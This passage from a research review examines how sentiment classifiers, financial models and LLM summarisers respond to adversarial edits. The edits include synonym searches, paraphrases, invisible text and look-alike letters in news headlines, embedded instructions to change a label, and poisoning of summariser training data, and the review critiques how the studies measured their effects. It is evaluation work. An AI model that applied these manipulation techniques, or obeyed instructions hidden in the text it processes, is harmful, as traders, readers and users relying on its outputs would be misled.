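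TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which means it found a damaging edit for about 87% of the reviews that BERT had labelled correctly. It changed about three words in a typical 20-word review and queried the model 166 times per review. In the FLUKE tests, which did not involve a search for damaging edits, word replacements changed whether small classifiers were right on only 5.7% of sentences. The two tests changed different numbers of words, but the search probably explains much of the gap between their results.

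Some of the edits that a search finds are not real failures, because they reverse the text's meaning and the model is right to change its label. Suppose a program proposes 100 substitutions, of which 90 keep the meaning and 10 reverse it. A fairly good model changes its label after 3 of the 90 and 9 of the 10. The search counts all 12 changes as successes, so three-quarters of the failures it reports are correct responses by the model. Requiring the edited text to stay similar to the original helps only if the similarity score detects reversed meanings, and embedding similarity often doesn't.

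Jin and colleagues had people check a sample, and report that the altered texts were similar in meaning to the originals and that people still classified them correctly. But the sentiment part of this check used sentences altered to mislead an older type of neural network than BERT. Later checks were less favourable. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* examined TextFooler and three similar methods, and its crowd workers often disagreed that the replacement words kept the meaning.

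*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a collection of altered texts for several language tasks, deals with this by having five annotators label each text and keeping it only if at least four agree on the original label. This removes many unfair examples, although some odd grammar and deliberate typos remain. The collection is also fixed, so it is no longer a worst-case test for newer models. An edit that misled a model in 2021 may have no effect on a current LLM, and other edits that nobody has looked for might mislead it.

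### Choosing the words with a smaller model

Finding the most damaging edits by querying an LLM can take hundreds of queries per text. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) used a method for Polish that needs fewer LLM queries. They trained a small classifier on each task, used it to estimate which words mattered most, and edited between one and ten of those words. They then tested the edited texts on three LLMs: Bielik 7B, which is designed for Polish, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three are small, and newer models have since replaced them.

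These edits test whether the words that matter to a small classifier also matter to an LLM. They do not come from a full worst-case search, because they do not depend on the LLM's answers.

Three of the five test sets concern sentiment. One contains reviews from the shopping site Allegro, scored from one to five. Another contains reviews of medical services and hotels, and the third contains reviews of products and universities. The table gives each LLM's accuracy on the original texts and its ASR for three of the ten kinds of edit. Here ASR is the share of correctly labelled texts that the model labels wrongly after the edit.

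| Reviews | Model | Accuracy before edits | Keyboard mistakes | Related words | Missing accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro | Bielik | 50% | 19.6% | 14.5% | 8.2% |
| Allegro | Mistral | 49% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| Allegro | Llama | 47% | 34.6% | 22.1% | 7.5% |
| Medicine and hotels | Bielik | 40% | 30.2% | 24.2% | 13.4% |
| Medicine and hotels | Mistral | 68% | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Medicine and hotels | Llama | 69% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
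| Products and universities | Bielik | 33% | 43.2% | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| Products and universities | Mistral | 66% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Products and universities | Llama | 67% | 13.7% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

Llama labelled only 47% of the Allegro reviews correctly before the edits, so an ASR of 34.6% means its accuracy could have fallen by at most about 16 points, not 34.6. Mistral's accuracy on medicine and hotels could have fallen by at most about 2 points.

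The highest rates come from models that did poorly on the original texts. Bielik labelled only a third of the product and university reviews correctly, so some of its correct labels were probably lucky guesses that almost any edit could change. On the Allegro reviews, a change of one point on the scale also counts as a failure. In one review that calls the product a typical fake, replacing a letter with a digit in the Polish word for "poor" raises the score from one to two. The review still counts as very negative, so the change would make little difference to a company that only wanted to find complaints.

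Targeting the most important words caused more failures. The clearest figures are for PolBERT, one of the small classifiers in the study. Keyboard mistakes in the most important word had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.7%, compared with 3.1% when the researchers used a ranking method little better than picking words at random. With ten words edited, the rates were 18.8% and 10.6%. Targeting raised the ASR by less than a factor of two, while editing ten words instead of one more than tripled it.

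Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that damaging the most important words may make a text hard for people to understand. This is a particular concern for short reviews, where ten edited words could include every expression of opinion. The small classifier may also choose different words from the ones that matter most to the LLM, so a search against the LLM itself could find more failures.

There is some evidence on larger models, though not for sentiment. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims. An older method based on typos, synonyms and paraphrases misled the model on at most about 1% of texts, while rewrites guided by an LLM misled it on 25% to 97%, depending on the dataset and method. The researchers read the rewrites aimed at Llama 3 70B and found that many from one of their two methods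 were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. Some of the changed labels may therefore be correct, since a spam message that has lost its sales pitch may no longer be spam.

### Financial news

In finance, someone might profit from changing a sentiment label, because some trading programs score news headlines or posts to decide what to buy and sell. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) studied an attacker who cannot edit other people's tweets but can quote them in a new one. In the paper's example, one such tweet changes a stock prediction from up to down.

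Companies also choose the wording of their own announcements. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment Spin*, used GPT-3 to rewrite negative financial sentences so that programs that count positive and negative words would misjudge them. This worked on nearly 99% of the sentences, while context-aware models such as BERT remained robust. The rewrites were aimed at word-counting programs, so this result is little evidence of how BERT would handle rewrites aimed at it.

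Researchers found many more failures when they targeted the context-aware models. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to paraphrase financial sentences and tested FinBERT, a small classifier trained on financial text, and FinGPT, a language model adapted to finance. The following figures come from tommijohnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, which reviews the version published in a journal in 2026. On the Financial PhraseBank, a standard set of labelled sentences, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. FinBERT's label changed on 30% of these sentences, and on 50% to 54% in two other datasets.

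In one of the review's examples, FinBERT gives a sentence a positive label if it says a company "narrowed" its loss, but a negative label if it says the loss "fell". The model seems to associate "fell" with bad news even when a loss fell. It made a similar mistake when a forecast that sales would be between two figures was reworded to say that they would "fall between" them.

FinBERT had also trained on the PhraseBank, so its 97.2% may partly reflect familiarity with the exact sentences. Some of the drop in accuracy would then come from losing that familiarity, which it wouldn't have with new text anyway. Familiarity can't explain the higher flip rates on the other two datasets. However, GPT-4o both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the sentiment, so any mistakes in its checks would count as failures by the other models.

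The kind of label change matters to a trader as well as the number of changes, because a change from positive to neutral might make a trading program miss a purchase, while a change from positive to negative might make it bet against the stock. According to tommijohnsen, FinGPT's labels mostly moved from positive to neutral, and fewer than 11% of its positive labels became negative. On the PhraseBank, more than 20% of FinBERT's positive labels became negative.

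A stronger search can produce a much higher ASR on the same kind of model. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 93.4% in tests that included FinBERT and the PhraseBank. The studies may count failures differently, but an ASR also depends on how thoroughly the program searches and how much it is allowed to change the text, so a low ASR could mean that the search was poor.

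*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) instead estimates mathematically when no paraphrase within a similarity limit can change a label. Suppose the label FinBERT assigns has a decision margin of 2.0, and the most damaging change within the limit can reduce that margin by 1.5. The label is then safe from every permitted paraphrase, including ones no search has tried. If the margin were only 1.0, a change that flips the label might exist, but there might be no natural sentence that produces it. The calculation is also approximate, because it assumes that small changes in the model's internal representation affect the margin proportionally.

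#### Headlines with invisible changes

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested newer LLMs with two fixed edits that readers would not see, rather than searching for the most damaging wording. One edit added the phrase "losses and layoffs" to a headline's web code so that browsers would not display it. The sentiment reversed for 86% of headlines with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 65.6% with FinBERT, 43% with GPT-5 and 40% with OpenAI's o3. Because the hidden phrase changes the meaning of the text that the model receives, a more negative label is a reasonable response. The fault is arguably in the program that passes hidden text to the model.

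GPT-5's result is also hard to interpret. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average score fell by only 0.10. If 43% of the headlines had gone from clearly positive to clearly negative, the average would have fallen by more than 0.8. Either most of the scores were close to zero, or many headlines became more positive, which a phrase about losses should not cause. Run-to-run variation might explain some of the reversals.

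The other edit replaced letters in company names with look-alikes from the Cyrillic alphabet. This hardly affected the sentiment labels. In a sample of nine Nvidia headlines, none of FinBERT's labels changed. But the trading system also had to match each headline to a company, and with FinBERT it failed on 99.1% of 6,012 edited headlines. With GPT-5, matching accuracy fell from 94.5% to 50.0%, and with o3 from 96.7% to 88.4%.

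The researchers then simulated 14 months of trading in ten stocks. They repeated the simulation, each time putting the look-alike letters in one company's headlines on a different day. Without any edits, the FinBERT system returned 19.22%. The edits reduced this by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.7 points in the worst case, which involved Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024. The same edit to Nvidia headlines the next day would have increased the return by 4.58 points. An attacker could identify the worst day only afterwards, so the average is a better guide to what one attack would achieve.

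Small changes in presentation can also affect whether an LLM acts on a false story. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave invented news to LLM agents that make their own trading decisions. Some stories misled the agents every time, but never after the researchers removed signs of credibility, such as a named source or a "BREAKING" tag, and left the claim unchanged. A careful reader would also trust a claim less without a source, so the change in behaviour is partly reasonable, but it is worrying that the agents accepted an invented source so readily.

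An instruction hidden in a text, such as an order to label it positive, changes the task instead of perturbing the text. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), such instructions reduced GPT-5's sentiment accuracy from 93.0% to 47.5%.

### Documents to be summarised

A summariser produces no label to change, so a search for damaging edits needs another target, such as a lower quality score. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (2023) introduced SummAttacker, a program that makes slight changes to source documents. These changes significantly lowered the performance of the summarisers of the time.

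*Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* instead exploits the weight that summarisers give to opening sentences, a form of position bias. If a model takes most of its summary from the first few sentences, changing those is likely to do more damage than changing later ones, and an attacker does not have to search the whole document. The study also altered training examples, after which the model tended to copy sentences from the source instead of writing its own. Altering training data is a different threat from editing the input because it changes the model and can affect summaries of documents that nobody has edited.

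Both studies tested summarisers such as BART, which are much smaller than current LLMs, so they are mainly of historical interest. Their success rates do not indicate how often a search would find a damaging edit for a newer model.

The choice of quality score also affects what a search finds. In the earlier example about bridge repairs, a program that searched for the lowest ROUGE score would choose the edit that led to the harmless rewording over the one that led to the false summary. It could report a large drop in quality without finding any factual errors. A factual consistency checker would be a better target here, but a search could exploit its mistakes too, for example by finding edits that lead to accurate summaries in a style the checker scores poorly. People therefore need to compare a sample of the summaries with their sources before treating the drop as real damage.

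## Experiments on summaries of edited documents

### What should stay the same

A sentiment label either changes or stays the same, but a summary can change in several ways, some of them harmless. Suppose a model summarises the story about the factory closure as "The company is closing its factory, with the loss of 400 jobs." Someone then edits the story without changing its meaning, and the model summarises it again. The table shows four summaries it might produce.

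| New summary | What changed |
|---|---|
| Some 400 people will lose their jobs when the company shuts its factory. | Only the wording |
| The company plans to invest elsewhere. | The content, because the main point is missing |
| The company is closing its factory, with the loss of 40 jobs. | A fact |
| The company is taking the sensible step of closing its factory, with the loss of 400 jobs. | The tone |

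Rewording a summary does no harm, but leaving out the main point, getting a number wrong or adding an opinion could mislead a reader. ROUGE and factual consistency checkers don't measure tone. The bridge repairs examples also showed that ROUGE can miss a wrong fact and a factual consistency checker can miss an omission.

When the input is a set of texts, such as customer reviews, a good summary also has to include minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of this with public opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and policy. In the test, 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on a question and then rated how well a summary represented it. A small model trained on these ratings then scored summaries by 18 LLMs, and the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. Nobody had edited the opinions, so a minority view that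 is missing from a summary after an edit may have been missing before the edit too.

Summaries of the same document also differ from run to run. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, had a Llama model summarise one news article 100 times with the same instruction and settings. The summaries' BERTScore similarity to a reference summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. A researcher who made one summary before an edit and one after it could see a large fall in this score that the edit did not cause.

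Bhatnagar and colleagues turn this spread into a stability coefficient, which is 1 minus the largest difference between any two scores. For this article it would be 0.70. The coefficient depends on the two most extreme summaries, so it tends to fall with more runs. An average over thousands of articles varies much less than the score of a single summary.

### Paraphrasing the most important sentences

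In a long article, a paraphrase of a minor sentence might never affect the summary. Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, therefore introduced relevance paraphrasing, which rewords only the sentences that a good summary would draw on. It has five steps:

1. Take an article and a reference summary, which the researchers treat as ideal.
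2. For each sentence of the reference summary, find the article sentence that contributed most to it. A program picks the one with the most similar words, giving extra weight to unusual words.
3. Paraphrase only those sentences and put them back into the article.
4. Have the model summarise both the original and the edited article.
5. Score both summaries against the reference and calculate the change.

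The edits were small. Articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories, averaged 19 sentences and had one-sentence reference summaries, so the researchers usually paraphrased only one sentence per article. In articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, they paraphrased up to about four sentences out of 33. They also used Reddit posts and News, a collection that other researchers had compiled to study fake news.

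The researchers used Llama 2 13B to write the paraphrases, then tested it as a summariser alongside GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mistral 7B and Dolly v2 7B, all of which are now outdated. The table gives relative changes in two scores, so a fall of 7.4% would take a ROUGE-1 score from 0.40 to 0.37.

| Articles | Measure | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | Dolly | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | −7.4% | −8.8% | −13.8% | −6.8% |
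| CNN and Daily Mail | BERTScore | −0.3% | −0.7% | −5.8% | −0.5% |
| XSum | ROUGE-1 | −2.8% | +16.2% | +0.7% | −3.7% |
| XSum | BERTScore | −0.1% | +0.3% | −0.5% | +0.0% |
| News | ROUGE-1 | −10.9% | −15.4% | −39.6% | −7.5% |
| News | BERTScore | −0.1% | −0.7% | −7.1% | +0.5% |
| Reddit | ROUGE-1 | −3.2% | −6.6% | −21.9% | −3.0% |
| Reddit | BERTScore | −0.1% | −0.8% | −18.8% | +2.1% |

ROUGE-2 fell further. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles it dropped by 21% to 32%, and Dolly's score on News dropped by 50%.

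Run-to-run variation does not explain these averages. When the researchers gave the models the same unedited articles twice, ROUGE-1 changed by less than 1% in most cases and by 2.4% at most. They conclude that LLMs summarise inconsistently and lose important information after the paraphrase.

#### Does a lower score mean a worse summary?

ROUGE can fall after a paraphrase even if the summary is just as good. In the bridge repairs example, harmless rewording halved a ROUGE-1 score. A model that copies a paraphrased sentence from the article would score lower for the same reason, even though its summary is still accurate.

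Relevance paraphrasing is especially likely to have this effect, because it selects the sentences that share the most words with the reference and then replaces those words. Several results fit this explanation. BERTScore, which gives credit for synonyms, hardly changed except with Dolly. ROUGE-2 fell more than ROUGE-1, as it would if the model kept the same content but phrased it differently. The older summarisers BART and Pegasus lost 13% and 14% of their ROUGE-1 scores on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Askari and colleagues interpret this as lower robustness, but it could also mean that these models copied more of the article's wording.

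The researchers also ran a control with Llama 2 on 2,000 articles from each of two collections. They paraphrased the same number of sentences, but chose them at random from those that had not contributed most to the reference.

| Articles | Measure | Most relevant sentences paraphrased | Other sentences paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | ROUGE-1 | −7.1% | −1.6% |
| CNN and Daily Mail | ROUGE-2 | −19.8% | −3.6% |
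| Reddit | ROUGE-1 | −3.9% | −0.7% |
| Reddit | ROUGE-2 | −16.2% | −2.2% |

This shows that Llama 2 did not simply do worse whenever an article contained paraphrased text. But the control does not show whether the summaries had worse content or only used different words. Paraphrasing a minor sentence would have less effect in either case, because the reference summary shares few words with that sentence. Paraphrasing the reference in the same way could have separated the two explanations.

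Most of the other measures of quality show little harm. GPT-3.5 rated the summaries from one to five for 16 combinations of model and collection. After the paraphrase, the average rating rose in eight combinations and fell in the other eight, and all but one of the changes were about 0.1 or less. However, GPT-3.5 gave most summaries an average of more than 4.6, so its ratings may not separate good summaries from mediocre ones.

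One score depends partly on whether the reference implies or contradicts the new summary. It fell by 0.6% to 3.2% on three collections but by 23.5% on Reddit. The Reddit result is hard to interpret because part of the score is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, so the original score could have been close to zero. A small change would then be a large percentage.

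Human ratings are more informative. The researchers recruited 22 students to rate all four models' summaries of XSum articles and Reddit posts. The table shows the results averaged over the two collections. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that the students judged faithful to the source text, and relevance is their rating of the choice of content, from one to five.

| Model | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after | Relevance before | Relevance after |
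|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 4.39 | 3.82 |
| Average of the other three | 0.71 | 0.74 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

Only GPT-3.5 got clearly worse, and the paraphrasing may not have been the cause. It summarised the original articles in September 2023 and the paraphrased ones in December, and OpenAI updated its models regularly, so a different version may have written the later summaries. This could also explain why GPT-3.5's ROUGE-1 score on XSum rose by 16% in the main experiment but fell by 3% in a smaller one at temperature zero.

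The references may also be unreliable. The students judged between 52% and 63% of the XSum references faithful, compared with 95% of GPT-3.5's summaries of the original articles, so a summary that moves further from its reference may be no worse. However, the study's definition of faithfulness mentions being on topic, so the students may not have checked every fact.

#### Choosing different sentences

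Askari and colleagues also report that the models drew on different parts of the article after the paraphrase. If true, this would mean the summaries changed in content, not just wording. They used the same word-matching program as before to trace each summary sentence to a sentence in the article. The shift was smallest for Mistral.

Their test at temperature zero, run on a tenth of the articles, weakens this evidence. ROUGE scores still fell in most cases, but the choice of sentences changed much less than the scores did. The researchers suggest that the smaller sample may be the reason, but a smaller sample would normally make two sets of results look more different. Randomness in the models' output may therefore have caused part of the shift in the main experiment. Another possible cause is that Llama 2 often didn't return the requested number of sentences, so the researchers picked sentences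 at random from its summary to get the right number.

Some of the paraphrases also changed the facts. In one Reddit post, the writer says that something happened five years ago and he is 18 now. In the paraphrase, he was 18 when it happened. Another paraphrase changed a news story's description of a dog from "dirt-covered and emaciated" to badly injured and severely underweight. If a model repeated either mistake in its summary, it would still be summarising the paraphrase correctly.

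Paraphrasing can also change a text's tone. "My 5th period isn't the greatest" became the much more formal "My fifth period is not particularly outstanding". The study did not measure the tone of the summaries, so it does not show whether paraphrasing an article makes its summary more favourable or more critical.

### Typos, missing words and synonyms

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, tested three kinds of edit to source documents:

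- Swapping letters within words and then deleting some words.
- Replacing words with synonyms.
- Paraphrasing the text with another model.

In these experiments, BART-base, Flan-T5-base and Mistral 7B summarised news articles and biomedical papers. All three models had been adapted to summarisation with LoRA, a training method that adds a small number of new weights to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The results may not apply to an LLM that is only instructed to summarise, without this training. All three models are also much smaller than current commercial LLMs.

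The table compares SMART, an existing training method for making models more robust, with S²R², the study's new method. ROUGE-L scores a summary against the reference based on the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. The ROUGE-L columns give the size of the relative change in this score. The distance columns give 1 minus the BERTScore similarity between the summaries of the original and edited documents.

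| Model and documents | Edit | ROUGE-L change, SMART | ROUGE-L change, S²R² | Distance, SMART | Distance, S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail | Typos and deletions | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail | Synonyms | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail | Paraphrase | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mistral, biomedical papers | Typos and deletions | 8.9% | 8.0% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
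| Mistral, biomedical papers | Synonyms | 5.9% | 5.5% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Mistral, biomedical papers | Paraphrase | 22.2% | 9.0% | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Paraphrasing changed the summaries most, probably because it alters far more of the document than the other edits do. BART's results also show that a large change in wording need not mean a large change in quality. With S²R², about 89% of the words in BART's news summaries differed after a paraphrase, by a standard measure of edits, but the summaries' overlap with the reference changed by only 0.6%.

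The effect of typos alone is unclear because the researchers always combined them with deletions. A reader can usually recover a word with two letters swapped, but a deletion may remove a name, a number or "not". If a drug's name has been deleted from the document, leaving the drug out of the summary is not a model error. The researchers did not test Mistral on the news articles, so the larger effect on Mistral could come from the technical vocabulary of the biomedical papers or from the model itself.

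#### Where the damage appears

Li and colleagues argue that an edit usually damages a few critical parts of a summary, such as a name, a causal claim or the conclusion, while the rest stays much the same. This is plausible, since a summary of a drug trial could keep nearly all its wording but give the wrong dose, and a similarity score for the whole summary might hardly change.

But their scores are averages over whole summaries, so they do not show where the damage occurs or distinguish names from numbers or early sentences from late ones. The training method is motivated by the idea that damage is concentrated in a few places, but the experiments do not test this idea directly.

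#### Training a model to keep each part stable

S²R² stands for semantic segment robustness regularisation. During training, the model processes the reference summary twice, once with the original document as its input and once with an edited version. A program splits the summary into segments at the punctuation marks and measures how far the model's internal representation of each segment moves. The training then penalises this movement, which the researchers call drift:

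penalty = (1/U) × Σ dᵤ + (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × dᵤ)

U is the number of segments, dᵤ is the drift of segment u, and β controls how much weight the worst segments get. The first part of the formula is the average drift. When β is large, the second part is close to the largest drift.

For example, suppose that four segments of a summary each drift by 0.02 and the fifth drifts by 0.60. The average drift is 0.136, the same as if all five segments had drifted by 0.136, but the largest drift is much higher and so is the penalty. Training with this formula therefore does more to correct one badly affected segment than to correct small changes everywhere. The full training objective also includes the usual error on the reference summary and a penalty on the size of the weights that LoRA adds.

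For BART on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the study reports that S²R² reduced the average ROUGE-L change by 81% compared with SMART, from 0.64% to 0.12%. But the three S²R² changes in the same results average 0.26% when rises and falls are both counted as positive, which would make the reduction about 60%. The 0.12% figure may be an average in which a rise after one edit cancelled a fall after another. SMART's change was already below 1%, so the improvement would make little difference to a reader. On XSum, however, the change was slightly larger with S²R² than with SMART.

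After a paraphrase, Mistral's ROUGE-L score changed by 9.0% with S²R², compared with 22.2% with SMART. S²R², the new method, was meant to keep the meaning stable, but the distance between the summaries before and after the edit was slightly greater than with SMART for all three kinds of edit.

With S²R², typos and deletions lowered Flan-T5's ROUGE-L score by 32% but changed only about 8% of the words in its summaries, and these two results are hard to reconcile. Both could occur if most of the changed words had matched words in the reference summaries. The researchers suggest that such a fall may partly reflect valid rewording, but there was little rewording if only 8% of the words changed.

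S²R² did best on unfamiliar documents. When BART was trained on news articles and then summarised biomedical papers, its combined instability score was 0.19 with S²R² and 0.33 with SMART. Most of the combined score comes from the BERTScore distance. S²R² also kept the added weights much smaller in every test, but smaller weights do not make the summaries more accurate.

Li and colleagues did not test the segment penalty and the weight penalty separately, so either one could be responsible for the gains. They also do not report ROUGE scores for the unedited documents. A method can reduce the relative change in a score without improving the summaries, for example by making the model write vague ones that fit both versions of a document.

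The evidence on typos and synonyms in documents is therefore weaker for summaries than for sentiment labels. The *METAL* results also come from outdated models and depend on a similarity cut-off. None of these experiments shows how often a few ordinary typos would cause a current LLM to include a false fact in a summary.

### The order of the text

Researchers can reorder the documents in a set, the sections of a long document or the sentences of a short one. Reordering a set is the fairest test if the documents have no natural order, because no document loses its context. Moving a scientific paper's conclusion to the middle makes the paper harder to follow, which may partly explain a worse summary.

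#### Documents in a set

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) used 120 American news articles about abortion, divided into 40 sets of three. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, summarised each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles, with an instruction to write a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly.

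The summaries were more similar to an article when it came first. An article's BERTScore similarity to the summary was 0.021 to 0.038 higher in first place than in second or third, whatever its stance. Second and third place did not differ significantly. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it should not consistently favour one position.

The effect was small, since position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in the BERTScore results. Ma suggests that the model adopted the first article's vocabulary and the structure of its argument, but the model may instead have included more of that article's facts, or only more of its typical phrases. BERTScore does not distinguish between these possibilities, although a reader would probably care more about facts or arguments than about phrases.

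Position had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or factual consistency, but this is weak evidence that the facts were unaffected. The consistency checker compared the summary with one article at a time, so a true statement from another article could lower the score. The statistical test also treated scores for different positions as independent, although the same 40 articles of each stance appeared in every position. A paired test might have detected smaller effects.

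The order of the texts could matter more when they are grouped by a characteristic of their writers. Ma, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) found that when tweets are grouped by dialect, the summary can favour the group that comes first. Similarly, if a company sorts its reviews by rating, the summary could lean towards the complaints or the praise, depending on which came first.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also identifies order bias as a problem in LLM summaries of public opinions. The models in that study summarised sets of opinions drawn from 300 people per question, so this bias may not be limited to small sets of long articles.

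#### The middle of long documents

The middle of a long input may get less attention than either end. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two Mixtral models on news articles and scientific papers, mostly in sets of five documents or sections. They also analysed existing summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written of 100-document sets.

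The summaries tended to be more faithful to the beginning of the input, and often to the end, than to the middle, so a graph of faithfulness by position is often U-shaped. When the researchers reordered the inputs, summaries were less faithful if the most important documents were in the middle. This result is better evidence of a position effect than the graph is, because the middle of an unedited paper may contain material that is harder to summarise.

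The researchers had to separate faithfulness from coverage, which is how much of a document the summary includes. If a summary has nothing about the third document, a checker that compares the two will give a low score, even if every statement in the summary is true. They therefore tried to remove the effect of coverage from their main analysis.

The automatic checker, MiniCheck, is a more serious limitation. Its average accuracy was 63.3% in the paper's comparison with human judgments on eight collections of summaries, where random guessing would score 50%. An average over many summaries can still reveal a trend if the checker makes the same kinds of mistake at every position, but the checker cannot reliably identify which summaries contained errors.

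A checker can have a position bias of its own. When Wan and colleagues reordered the source documents but left the summaries unchanged, the accuracy of a GPT-4o checker changed by up to 7.8 percentage points. They therefore recommend checking a summary against each document separately and keeping the highest score. If a researcher gives an LLM judge the whole reordered input, a change in the rating might come from the judge rather than the summary.

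*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) gives more direct evidence about coverage. Models had to answer a question about a long document by writing a summary and quoting the passages that supported it. Before extra training, all of the models took too little evidence from the middle of the document. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one collection, so the location of the important material doesn't fully explain the models' neglect of the middle.

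Training the models on documents with shuffled sections could reduce this bias, but it lowered the quality of their citations and evidence compared with training on unshuffled documents. This may be because the order of a document helps a model find related passages, and a model that learns to ignore order loses some of that help.

#### Newer models

In question answering, the position of the document containing the answer affects accuracy less for larger and newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

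| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The test used 500 questions in each language, so a difference of two or three points between the best and worst of five positions could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's results are therefore consistent with little or no position bias. Models like this one probably have less trouble with the middle of long inputs than the older findings suggest, at least in English.

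Summarising differs from question answering, however, where the question indicates which document matters and the model only has to find it. To summarise 20 documents, a model has to determine how much space to give each one. A model that can find any fact on request might still base the structure of its summary on the first document, as Gemini 2.5 Flash may have done with the news articles.

#### Shuffled sentences and tone

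*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) is one of the few studies that connect order with tone. In one test, a program randomly shuffled the sentences of the source before Llama 3 8B summarised it. A measure of how much of the source the summary covered rose from 0.843 to 0.891, and a score for primacy bias (excessive reliance on the beginning) rose from 7.0% to 11.5%.

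A model's reliance on the opening of a text could explain both results, even though they seem contradictory. Such a model normally misses what comes later. After shuffling, the opening contains sentences from every part of the original, so a summary based on it may cover more of the whole.

Summaries also changed the source's framing more often after shuffling, at a rate of 21.2%, which suggests that order can affect tone as well as content. The model did not necessarily misread the text, though. If shuffling moves a review's closing "but I loved it" to the middle, a less favourable summary may be fair.

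The news experiment is less informative about tone because it measured each summary's similarity to the articles but not its stance. A summary could use more of the first article's vocabulary and still give both sides equal weight. Ma proposes measuring stance directly in future work.

### Irrelevant text

Documents often contain unrelated text. For example, a program that copies an article from a web page may also copy menus, advertisements, cookie notices and headlines of other stories. A model might include this unrelated text in its summary, and might also leave out a fact from the article to make room for it, especially if the summary has a word limit.

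There is little direct evidence on how often either of these happens with LLMs. Askari and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues that added noise from text extraction to the input, but it tested older summarisers. Most related research on LLMs is about question answering.

The closest experiment is in *ACoRN* (2025), a paper on condensing search results. A small model, Flan-T5-large, summarised the search results for a question, and Llama 3.1 8B answered the question from the summary. The researchers added irrelevant documents or documents with factual errors. The factual errors affected the accuracy of the answers more than the irrelevant documents did.

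This makes sense, because a model given the question can easily filter out a document about another subject, while a document with the wrong date for the right event looks useful. But a general summary has no question to separate relevant from irrelevant text, so clutter may be harder to filter out. The test also measured only whether the final answer was right, so a summary with an advertisement in the middle would pass if Llama still answered correctly.

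The location of the irrelevant text may matter too. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) tested passages that seem related to a question but do not answer it. On a measure of how much they distract a model, these passages scored 36% to 44% when placed at the beginning or end of the input and 28% to 34% in the middle. Accuracy was about 6 points lower on average when the input included one of these passages than when it included only weaker distractions.

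If summarisers respond in the same way, web clutter is badly placed, since menus tend to come before an article and links to other stories after it. Links to related stories could be the most harmful, because they often mention the same people and events. A summariser might report a fact from one of those headlines as part of the main story, and a consistency checker would accept the result if the source document still included the clutter.

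A direct test would need to measure both kinds of harm. Researchers could list the main facts of an article, add an off-topic sentence, and record whether that sentence appears in the summary and which of the listed facts disappear. They would need several summaries of each version, because a fact that the model includes in only half its summaries could disappear by chance. A similarity score alone would not be enough, because the tests of factual consistency checkers showed that an irrelevant sentence copied from the source can raise a summary's score.

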